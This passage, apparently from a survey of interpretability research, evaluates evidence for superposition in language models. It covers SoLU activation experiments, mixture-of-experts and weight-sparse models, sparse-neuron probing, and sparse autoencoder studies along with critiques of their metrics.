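Some evidence from language models counts against pure chance. *Signal in the Noise* used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features in the small language models Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small that are unrelated in meaning but interfere with each other. Some of these pairs appeared in both models, and interventions based on them also worked on other models. Independent random weights wouldn't produce such agreement. But the models learned from similar kinds of text, so the features may be related in ways their labels don't reveal.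 Two features can also interfere without sharing a particular neuron, so the result doesn't directly measure the collisions Lecomte and colleagues describe.

Lecomte and colleagues propose a more direct intervention, which they had not tried. They would duplicate a polysemantic neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, so that the network's output stays the same. They would then add a little noise to the incoming weights to make the copies slightly different, and continue training. Ideally, each copy would take over one of the two features.

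Separation of the copies alone would not identify the cause, because the duplication also adds a neuron. If the network had been short of neurons, it would use the new one to reduce interference, and the loss should fall. If the features had shared a neuron by chance, without raising the loss, the copies could separate while the loss stayed about the same. A stricter version would keep the width constant by removing an unused neuron for each one added. Features that shared a neuron only by chance could still separate without raising the loss, but a layer with a real shortage would have no unused neuron to remove.

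## What happens when the activation function is changed in language models

If neurons are polysemantic only by chance, or because nothing aligns features with individual neurons, a change that separates the features shouldn't make a network perform worse. But if polysemanticity lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons, separating them should hurt performance. Researchers can test this in real language models by changing the architecture, retraining, and comparing the neurons and the loss with those of the original model.

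In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the activation function in the MLP layers of transformers with a new one, SoLU, which they designed to discourage polysemantic neurons.

### A function that makes neurons compete

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each number and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. SoLU multiplies each neuron's total by that neuron's softmax weight:

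SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

GELU, the more common activation function, is roughly x · sigmoid(1.7x), so it multiplies each neuron's total input x by a factor that depends only on x. In SoLU, that factor also depends on every other neuron in the layer, and strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones.

| Totals of four neurons | Softmax weights | SoLU output |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.95, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
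| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.25 each | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0.25 each | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | 0.48, 0.02, 0.48, 0.02 | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |

The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU keeps 95% of the first one's length and only 25% of the second's. SoLU therefore leaves a feature with its own neuron almost unchanged, but removes three quarters of the strength of a feature spread over four neurons.

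However, the vector (2, 2, 2, 2) could also come from four features that each have their own neuron and happen to occur together. SoLU gives the same output in both cases, so it penalizes having many active features as well as spreading one feature out.

### Rating 660 neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained pairs of transformers with up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters. The models in each pair differed only in the activation function, except that the SoLU models also had an extra normalization step, described below. The researchers compared 60 random neurons from each model at five sizes (1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers).

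Some of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each one came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

With SoLU, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in the models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer models. Each group had 60 neurons, so the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of about 9 points. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gain of 25 points repeated at four sizes, but it could easily explain the gain at 64 layers, from 20 neurons to 25.

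Elhage and colleagues don't know why the largest model benefited less. They suggest that its neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize, or that something about deep models weakens SoLU's effect.

They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model with the extra normalization but the ordinary activation function. This model scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models. So the normalization may account for part of the improvement, but 60 neurons from one model are too few to say how much.

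SoLU seems to have helped most in the first MLP layer, where the researchers had previously made almost no progress. They found separate neurons there for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Later layers were harder to interpret. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a project that summarized neurons in SoLU models as graphs of the words that activate them. The graphs were accurate for early layers and gradually became less accurate in later ones.

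### Doubts about the ratings

Elhage and colleagues later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure because it relied on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly. They had hoped these examples would be a good guide to the neuron's whole range of activations, but further experiments made them doubt this, especially for architectures designed to make large activations clean.

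SoLU is such an architecture, and it also changes which examples count as the strongest. Suppose a layer has eight neurons. If one neuron's total is 3 and the others are at 0, its SoLU activation is 2.2. If its total is 4 but three other neurons are also at 4 and the rest are at 0, its activation is only 1.0. With GELU, its activation would be higher on the second input. The top examples for a SoLU neuron therefore come from texts in which its total is well above those of the other neurons in the layer, and these texts may be more likely to share an obvious theme.

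Some of the gain could come from which examples the raters saw rather than from what the network learned. This could be checked without retraining by ranking the ordinary model's examples with the SoLU formula and rating its neurons again.

One of the three raters, however, was less willing to ignore small activations and found a larger gain than the others, from about 20% to about 60%. But that rater also saw only passages that contained strong activations.

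### How normalization removed the cost

In preliminary experiments, SoLU on its own made neurons much more interpretable but substantially reduced performance. The models performed about as well as ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss in performance was greater for larger models.

Adding LayerNorm after SoLU, which subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, removed this loss in performance. Every SoLU model then performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. Results on other tests were similar overall, though the SoLU models were better at arithmetic and worse at trivia.

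Unfortunately, LayerNorm also undoes much of what SoLU does. In a layer of eight neurons, two inputs of equal length come out as follows:

| Totals | After SoLU | Length after SoLU | After LayerNorm | Length after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 on one neuron, 0 on seven | 3.55 and 0 | 3.55 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 2.83 |
| 2 on four neurons, 0 on four | 0.44 and 0 | 0.88 | 1 and −1 | 2.83 |

SoLU makes the spread-out vector four times shorter than the concentrated one, and LayerNorm makes them equally long again. Multiplying a vector by any positive number doesn't change the output of LayerNorm. Softmax divides every neuron's exponential by the same sum, so LayerNorm cancels that sum:

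LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The division that makes the neurons compete therefore doesn't affect later layers. It changes only the activations before LayerNorm, which are the ones the researchers inspected.

The exponential still nearly erases a feature spread across several neurons when another neuron is strongly active, but the feature can get through when none is. Suppose one feature puts 1 on each of four neurons. If it occurs alone, the gap between those neurons and the inactive ones is 2 after LayerNorm. If another feature also puts 4 on a fifth neuron, the exponential turns the ratio of 4 to 1 into about 80 to 1, and the gap shrinks to 0.04.

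Elhage and colleagues suspect that their models learned two tiers of features in this way. Features aligned with neurons dominate when present, while unaligned features pass through as weak activations that LayerNorm enlarges. This would make the unaligned features even harder to study than in an ordinary model, because they would barely show in the activations before LayerNorm.

They checked this idea on a neuron that seems to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One of them took about a thousand examples from across the neuron's range of activation and sorted them by whether they fitted that description. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to it after LayerNorm than before. Smuggled features would produce this pattern, but this was an informal check of a single neuron, and the person sorting knew which examples were which.

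### Does the cost point to superposition?

Elhage and colleagues call their result the first real, "albeit circumstantial", evidence for preferring superposition to other explanations. Performance fell when features spread across neurons were suppressed and recovered when such features could pass through again, as we would expect if the network has to represent more features than it has neurons.

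But there are at least three other explanations, the simplest of which is the scale of the layer's output. Early in training, when no neuron stands out, softmax gives each neuron in a layer of 4,096 a weight of roughly 1/4,096, so the layer's output is close to zero. The output would shrink more in wider layers, which could explain why larger models lost more, although softmax acted on blocks of neurons in the larger models, which may have limited this effect. LayerNorm corrects the scale immediately, which is partly why the researchers originally added it.

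SoLU might also make training harder in other ways, for instance because a few dominant neurons receive most of the gradient. Elhage and colleagues trained all their SoLU models with the ordinary models' settings and did not tune them for SoLU. Finally, the performance loss could arise because SoLU penalizes features that are active at the same time. Even a layer with a clean neuron for every feature would then perform worse if texts typically contain many features at once.

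Several controls could separate these explanations:

- Replace LayerNorm with a single learned multiplier for the whole layer. This would correct the average scale without enlarging weak vectors relative to strong ones. If performance recovered, scale was probably the problem.
- Tune the learning rate for SoLU alone and train for longer. A gap that closes would point to optimization.
- Widen the MLP layer while keeping SoLU without LayerNorm. A shortage of neurons predicts that the cost shrinks, while the scale explanation predicts that it grows.
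- Train on synthetic data with fewer features than neurons and vary how many occur together. Superposition predicts no cost here, however many occur together.

Elhage and colleagues report none of these, so the performance loss is only weak evidence for superposition. The left/right check is more specific, because a correction of scale alone wouldn't explain why unrelated texts activate the neuron. But the check shows only that some features aren't aligned with neurons, not that there are more features than neurons.

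### Swapping functions in toy models

The choice of activation function matters a great deal in toy models, where the features are known. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, a small student project, repeated the compression experiment from *Toy Models of Superposition* with six activation functions. The networks compressed 10 features into 5 dimensions and applied the function to the reconstructed output.

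With tanh, the network behaved almost like a linear one, keeping the most important features and dropping the rest no matter how sparse they were. This makes sense because tanh lets through spurious negative values, which a ReLU would set to zero. With GELU and the similar function SiLU, at most two features usually shared a dimension, and one of them dominated. SoLU, which was designed to reduce the mixing of features, produced some superposition of every feature at every level of sparsity.

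This doesn't contradict the language-model result, because SoLU acts in a different place in the toy model. There, it makes the ten reconstructed features compete, although the model may need to reconstruct several correctly at once. As before, nothing pushes features to align with the hidden dimensions.

The project's measure of features per dimension probably also reflects the size of the weights. In a larger version with 200 features and 20 dimensions, the project reports nearly 20 features per dimension for SoLU and sigmoid, even though there are only 10 features for each dimension.

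An informal repeat with 26 activation functions besides ReLU got a different result for SoLU. When features were very sparse, SoLU showed less superposition than ReLU, apart from many weak overlaps. Similar functions could also lead to very different amounts of superposition with little difference in loss. If this holds up, a low loss doesn't require a particular amount of superposition, at least in these small models.

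### Activation functions and experts in chess models

OpenAI reports that changing the activation function in the models it trained improved the scores of automated neuron explanations. In the most direct later comparison, *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) found no such benefit for the SoLU activation function. They trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next character in records of chess games. Chess is useful because the position on the board provides a list of properties that neurons might represent, such as which piece is on a given square.

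For each property, they found the neuron that detected it best and calculated that neuron's F1 score, which is high only if the neuron catches most cases with few false alarms. They call the average of these scores "coverage". The table also includes two mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each input to two of eight separate blocks of neurons.

| Model | Loss | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
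| GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 |
| ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 |
| SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 |
| GEGLU (GELU multiplied by a second weighted sum) | 0.209 | 0.255 |
| Switch Transformer (standard experts) | 0.212 | 0.424 |
| MoE-X (ReLU experts, routed to keep few neurons active) | 0.211 | 0.428 |

SoLU did worse than GELU on both measures, possibly because the two SoLU studies measured different things. A neuron that is clean only when strongly active would look interpretable to someone reading its top examples, but it would miss many positions in which the property holds, which lowers its F1 score. Coverage also counts only the meanings on its list, so it can underrate a neuron that tracks something else, such as a familiar opening.

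GEGLU had the lowest loss and the lowest coverage. Gated functions like it are common in modern language models, and there is some reason to expect them to help neurons specialize. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026), networks with gated functions needed fewer training examples than networks with ReLU or GELU to learn synthetic data made of clusters, each with its own prediction rule. But that result is about how fast networks learn, and the chess result suggests that faster learning needn't produce neurons that match human concepts.

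The expert models had higher coverage and slightly lower loss than GELU. Yang and colleagues matched the number of active parameters, so the expert models had four times as many neurons, 16,384 instead of 4,096. With more neurons, each property is more likely to match one well by chance. The same problem affects their finding that coverage rises as ordinary MLP layers get wider. Measuring coverage for random directions in layers of each width would show how much of the increase comes from the number of neurons alone.

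They also report that making fewer neurons active usually raised coverage, but that the sparsest models didn't have the best coverage. In the table, ReLU has lower coverage than GELU. In the standard expert model, replacing GELU with ReLU cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166, while coverage barely changed, from 0.424 to 0.418. The score for reconstructing the board from the neurons rose from 0.734 to 0.829.

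### Experts in large language models

*Toy Models of Superposition* predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested a related claim on 12 existing language models. It trained classifiers to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and kinds of code, using only a few neurons as input. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often identified a concept almost as well as a larger group did, while in ordinary models the classifiers usually needed several neurons.

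The gap was larger when the router used a smaller share of the experts. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. Size alone doesn't explain the advantage, because OLMoE, which uses 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, did better than OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion.

The comparison still favors expert models in two ways. Herbst and colleagues picked the best layer for each concept, and in expert models also the best expert, so with 16 layers of 64 experts they had 1,024 candidates to choose from instead of 16. They also tested each expert only on the tokens its router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. The existing models they compared also differ in training data and in loss, so the results can't show how much separating the neurons hurts performance. A neuron that identifies one concept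 well could also respond to others outside the list of 58.

### Removing most of the weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most weights to be zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. Each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a feature over many coordinates. They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark.

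For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it when everything else was frozen at its average activation. These parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as their counterparts in ordinary models with the same loss. In the circuit for quotation marks, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double ones. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the result to individual weights, finding that a substantial share of the nonzero ones can be interpreted, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

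At a fixed model size, removing more weights made the tasks' circuits smaller but raised the loss. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant made the circuits smaller and lowered the loss, so a large enough model can have both clean circuits and a low loss. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability.

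A shortage of neurons would explain why extra width helps, but sparse weights also change how features align with the residual stream's axes. Rotating the stream would turn a weight matrix that is mostly zeros into one with hardly any zeros, so limiting the number of nonzero weights favors the original axes over rotated ones. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better alignment rather than extra width. Training wide models with the same limit applied in randomly rotated coordinates would separate the two effects. If only width matters, the original coordinates should be as interpretable in these models as in those trained without the rotation.

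Like Yang and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity helps but too much hurts. They also report that many nodes still contribute to several concepts, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful in itself, or that their layers are still too narrow, even with thousands of neurons.

Bricken and colleagues expect some polysemanticity to remain however wide the layers are. They first thought that an architecture could prevent it, but that the model would perform much worse. Their experiments with one active neuron at a time convinced them that no architecture would make a language model fully monosemantic under the standard training loss. If they are right, widening a weight-sparse model should reduce polysemanticity only up to a point, and Gao and colleagues' models are probably too small to show that limit.

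## What probes and dictionary learning show in trained language models

Changing the activation function or the number of neurons produces a different network, so researchers have also looked for features in unmodified language models, mainly with two methods. A probe tests for a property the researcher chose in advance. Dictionary learning finds recurring directions in the activations, and the researcher then works out what each one means.

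The proposed causes predict different findings. If training merely left the features along rotated directions, there should be no more feature directions than neurons, and some rotation should separate them all. If the layer compresses its features, a good search should find more features than dimensions, and no rotation should separate them all. If the computation needs shared neurons, a later layer should use the features on one neuron together. If features share neurons by chance, the groups of features on a neuron should be mostly small and should differ when training starts from different random weights.

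### Compound words on shared neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models, which are open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. An ordinary probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as whether it is in French, from all the activations in a layer. Gurnee and colleagues limited each probe to k neurons. Setting k = 1 identifies the neuron that best detects the property, and increasing k shows how many neurons a good detector needs. They tested more than 100 properties, including languages, parts of speech and facts about people.

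The clearest cases of neurons shared between unrelated features involved 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". The researchers looked for neurons that were active for the compound but not for other word pairs containing one of its two words, and found many that did this almost perfectly. But on ordinary text, the same neurons were active for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most came from German words starting with "Schönhe", so looking only at those examples would have missed nearly everything else it responded to.

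A later layer can still identify a compound word by combining neurons. Suppose three neurons each have an activation of 1 for "social security". Each also responds to other phrases, with activations of up to 2, but no other phrase activates more than one of the three. Their sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 2 for anything else. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons whose sum separates "social security" almost perfectly from all other word combinations they observed. This code works well because only one word pair can end at each position in a text, so two compound words never occur at the same position and interfere with each other.

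Rotation alone doesn't explain these neurons. A feature along an arbitrary direction would have only a tiny component on each neuron, so no single neuron could detect it nearly perfectly. Chance collisions between two features don't explain neurons that respond to dozens of phrases either. A shortage of neurons fits better, since there are presumably far more useful phrases than neurons. But the researchers probed for only 21 compounds and didn't count how many features a layer represents. The computational explanation also fits, because recognizing a pair of words is a logical AND, and networks can spread each AND over many shared neurons.

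Gurnee and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. In an idealized model of the task, neurons need large incoming weights and strongly negative biases for features to share them. Roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers showed this pattern much more strongly than the rest. The pattern alone is not enough to establish superposition, because the monosemantic neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks also had negative biases.

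### Dedicated neurons in the middle layers

In the middle layers, the probes found neurons that seem to respond to a single property of the surrounding text, such as being in French, in the programming language Go, or from the US patent office. The Go neuron is active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and barely affected other text. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, the corresponding increase was 0.2%.

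Early and middle layers use the same activation function, so a lack of special axes can't explain why only some of these layers have so many polysemantic neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that properties like "French" are important enough to get a whole neuron, and may be harder to store in shared neurons because several such properties can be present at once. This matches the toy models, in which the most important features get their own neurons and rarer ones share neurons.

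The researchers emphasize that they can't prove these neurons are monosemantic, since they could easily miss a rare second meaning. One neuron that detects the titles of scientific papers had an F1 score above 0.95, yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and section titles accounted for the rest.

A property that a probe can detect only from several neurons is also not necessarily in superposition. A model might represent "living female soccer player" with three monosemantic neurons, one for being alive, one for being female and one for soccer. A probe with one neuron would then fail and a probe with three would succeed, just as if the feature were spread over three polysemantic neurons.

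The effect of model size is also ambiguous. On average, larger models represented properties with fewer neurons. This held for programming languages and facts about people, but parts of speech and compound words changed little. If a shortage of neurons causes them to be shared, larger models should share neurons less for compound words too, unless they use the extra neurons for phrases that smaller models never learned.

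### How a sparse autoencoder works

Probes can find only the properties that someone thinks to test. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of directions. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it turns an activation vector x into a longer list f of latents and then rebuilds x from them:

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is a direction of length 1 in activation space, and the matching entry of f is how active that latent is. Training minimizes

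L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the latents' activations. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, the second rewards using few latents, and λ sets the balance between them.

The penalty makes the directions meaningful. In the earlier rotated code, "French" has the direction (0.71, 0.71). A dictionary whose latents lie along the neuron axes needs both of them to rebuild a French news story, each with an activation of 0.71, for a penalty of 1.41λ. If a latent lies along the French direction instead, it can rebuild the story alone with an activation of 1, for a penalty of λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so the lower penalty leads training to favor the latent that matches the feature.

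Here the autoencoder has undone a rotation, using two latents for two neurons. Given five latents, it could also recover the five features in the pentagon. We would therefore expect clean latents whether the features are rotated or compressed.

Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a fairly weak method, the sparse autoencoder, because more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms might extract features that the network itself cannot read. A sparse autoencoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own MLP layers.

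### Thousands of latents from 512 neurons

Bricken and colleagues applied this method to the one-layer model in which one neuron responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from the model's 512 neurons, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They mostly analyzed a dictionary of 4,096 latents, of which 460 were almost never active. Excluding those leaves about seven latents per neuron.

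One of the researchers rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. To avoid relying only on the examples with the strongest activations, he scored samples from 412 ranges of activation, covering 162 latents and neurons. The team counted a score above 8 as quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for the latents' ranges and 0 for the neurons', which means he couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

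The latents' effects on the output were also interpretable. Given a description based only on when a latent was active, a language model was right 74% of the time about which words the latent made more likely, compared with 58% for neurons and 50% for guessing. This is valuable evidence because the autoencoder never sees the output during training.

A feature can be nearly impossible to see by looking at individual neurons, as a latent for Arabic script shows. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is above 5. The latent's direction has sizable components on 27 neurons. The neuron most correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic accounts for only a small fraction of that neuron's activity.

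Neel Nanda replicated the work on another one-layer model and found that 4% of the latents' directions were well explained by a single neuron, another 4% by two to ten neurons, and the other 92% were spread over many neurons. He also found that the neuron axes still differed from other directions. If the latents are a good guide to the features, this suggests that a coordinate-wise activation function aligns few features with individual neurons.

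Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model from different random weights. The median latent had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest match in the second model, compared with 0.46 for the median neuron. The models may therefore have learned similar features but distributed them differently over their neurons, as we would expect if chance influences which features share a neuron. However, each latent had eight times as many possible matches as each neuron, which by itself raises the best correlation.

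The researchers concluded that some version of the superposition hypothesis is probably true. They cited the number of interpretable latents, latents whose activation seems to track how strongly a feature is present, and "interference weights", which are small, noise-like effects that a latent has on unrelated words. For example, the two models' Arabic latents had a correlation of 0.91 in their activations but only 0.23 in their effects on individual words, because they had similar effects on Arabic characters but randomly different effects on most other words.

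Overlapping feature directions would produce such noise, but so could the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. The MLP layer's output has to pass through this stream, so the effects of the layer's features on some words would be mixed together even if the features themselves were at right angles.

### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance.

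In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were never active, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary still had roughly 12 million active latents. Anthropic didn't disclose the width of the residual stream, but it must be a tiny fraction of that number.

In a random subset of latents from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any MLP neuron in earlier layers. The latents were also easier to interpret than neurons, both in automated tests and in a manual inspection of 50 of each.

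Some latents represent quite abstract properties. One is active on many kinds of programming errors, including misspelled variables and division by zero, but not on misspellings in ordinary English. Forcing it to a high value on correct code made the model produce an error message. Forcing it to a strongly negative value on faulty code made the model give the output the code would have produced without the bug.

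These interventions are good evidence that the model uses the direction, but much weaker evidence for compression, because a direction in a rotated orthogonal code could have the same effects. To support compression, researchers would have to show that there are more directions with distinct effects than there are dimensions, and they tested only a small selection of directions.

### Would a rotation do as well?

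The most direct evidence on rotation comes from comparing sparse autoencoders with methods that find no more directions than there are dimensions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison in the residual streams of small Pythia models, using autoencoders with twice as many latents as dimensions.

One of the alternatives was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. PCA can fail even when the feature directions are only rotated relative to the neurons. If the "French" and "recipe" features are independent, equally common and at right angles, the activations vary equally in every direction of the plane they span, so PCA can't distinguish the two feature directions from any other perpendicular pair.

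Independent component analysis (ICA) is a fairer test, because it looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. It could recover "French" and "recipe" after a rotation, but it can't find more directions than there are dimensions.

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 directions from each method by how well a language model could predict their activations from a written description. In early layers, the autoencoder's latents scored far higher than the residual stream's original coordinates, random directions, PCA and ICA. The advantage shrank in later layers. ICA did about as well at layer 4, and the autoencoder offered hardly any improvement in the final layer.

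The results from early layers are therefore evidence against the idea that features are merely rotated, but the results from later layers don't settle the question. The researchers suggest that autoencoders may work less well in later layers, or that later features are harder to describe from the input alone. ICA was also at a disadvantage because it converged so slowly that they ran it on only about 4 million activation vectors.

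The researchers also compared the autoencoder with PCA in a causal test. The model had to complete sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives someone a snack. They replaced the values of selected latents with those from a sentence with "Vanessa" instead of "Bob", then measured how closely the model's predictions matched its predictions for the Vanessa sentence. They needed to change fewer latents than principal components, and the total change to the activations was smaller. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage. But the test did not include ICA, which is better suited than PCA to undoing a rotation.

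Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had 512 latents for 512 neurons, yet it included recognizable latents for French, text in capital letters and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). Dictionary learning can therefore find many clean latents without assuming more features than neurons.

A better experiment would compare a dictionary restricted to perpendicular directions with one allowed more latents than dimensions, at the same reconstruction error and the same average number of active latents. If features are merely rotated, the larger dictionary should be little better at predicting how edits change the output.

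### What the size of a dictionary can show

The researcher chooses the number of latents before training, so a dictionary of 131,072 latents doesn't show that the layer represents 131,072 features. Even the number of interpretable latents can be misleading, because a larger dictionary often has several latents where a smaller one has a single latent.

In Bricken and colleagues' model, the dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, and the dictionary with 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters, another to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text. These distinctions are real, and the model may well use them. But one larger dictionary had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts, and it is unclear whether these are separate features or combinations of a feature for "the" with features for topics.

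Such splitting can lower the loss even when the layer needs only two dimensions. Suppose a layer represents the positions of cities on a unit circle, using one neuron for east–west and another for north–south. Four latents, spaced 90 degrees apart, can reconstruct every position, but a city halfway between two of them requires a total activation of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced latents, the worst-case total falls to 1.08, and with sixteen it falls to 1.02. Each larger dictionary therefore lowers the penalty on total activation, and each latent has a clear meaning, such as "cities in the northeast", even though the layer represents only two quantities.

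Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that some features may be continuous families of this kind, in which case there may be no correct number of features. They also found that splitting follows a pattern, with similar latents pointing in similar directions. This is compatible with a version of superposition in which related features form tight clusters, but it also means counting latents can't establish how many features a layer has.

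### Interpretable latents in random networks

If interpretable latents reveal what a network has learned, they should be rare in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training sparse autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia models:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training
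- a model with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights, either with or without the trained embeddings
- a trained model that received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding

The last version was a control, because a word no longer had a consistent representation. For each autoencoder, the researchers had a language model describe 100 randomly chosen latents and then judge, from each description, whether marked tokens activated that latent.

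In the larger models, trained and random networks had similar scores, while the noise control scored close to chance. In the smaller models, the random networks did worse relative to the trained ones. This may be why Bricken and colleagues saw a clearer difference between trained and random networks when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model. In the shuffled model, they found many latents for single tokens but could make little sense of the others.

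Heap and colleagues suggest how a random network could produce interpretable latents. If an activation vector is a sparse sum of token directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives another sparse sum with the same coefficients but new directions. An autoencoder can then recover the tokens, even though the network has learned nothing. Their toy experiments suggest that random networks may also make their inputs sparser, but don't establish which effect matters more.

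This is a serious problem for the argument that finding more interpretable latents than dimensions shows a model has learned to compress features. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, many more than the residual stream has dimensions, so even random embeddings must overlap. An autoencoder could find more interpretable latents than dimensions in those random embeddings, even though training did not select the overlap for its benefits.

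Heap and colleagues did find that the latents of trained and random networks differed in how widely their activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, each latent's activity became more spread out in later layers, as one would expect if the latents represented more abstract properties. In the random models, latents tended to respond to one token or a few, and this didn't change with depth. The researchers claim only that the usual scores fail to show what else autoencoders may find in trained models.

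This objection applies less to interventions. A random network makes no sensible predictions, so it has no counterpart to the latent that makes Claude report a nonexistent programming error.

### Directions that barely move

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, they fixed the latents' directions at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent is active. In a "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

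They tested these versions mainly on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with 73,728 latents for 2,304 dimensions. Their headline comparison is striking:

| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of latent descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

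But the soft-frozen directions, which did best, are not fully random, because they can move a long way toward real features. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

The fully frozen versions are a cleaner control, and they did worse on most measures. With about 160 active latents, they explained 58% to 60% of the variance. With frozen encoder weights, only about 30% of the latents had descriptions more than 70% accurate. With frozen directions, the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62. The frozen versions did surprisingly well at detecting concepts, and the one with frozen directions matched the trained autoencoder at one setting. The researchers point out that among tens of thousands of latents,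 some will match a given concept by chance.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders recover features that are known to be in superposition. They generated activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all among the most common. The fourth kind, which keeps a fixed number of latents active, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, the fourth kind recovered 99.9%, while one of the other three recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

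This makes the evidence harder to interpret, because an autoencoder can produce a good reconstruction without finding the true features, and it can miss most of them even when the layer is compressed. The paper presents its results as a criticism of current tests, not as proof that sparse autoencoders don't work.

### Latents that mix concepts

A sparse autoencoder's latents can be polysemantic too. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* analyzes why, but its results concern these latents, not the neurons of the model that the autoencoder is used to explain. Its main theoretical results assume that the model's concepts lie at right angles to each other, so any mixing comes from the autoencoder.

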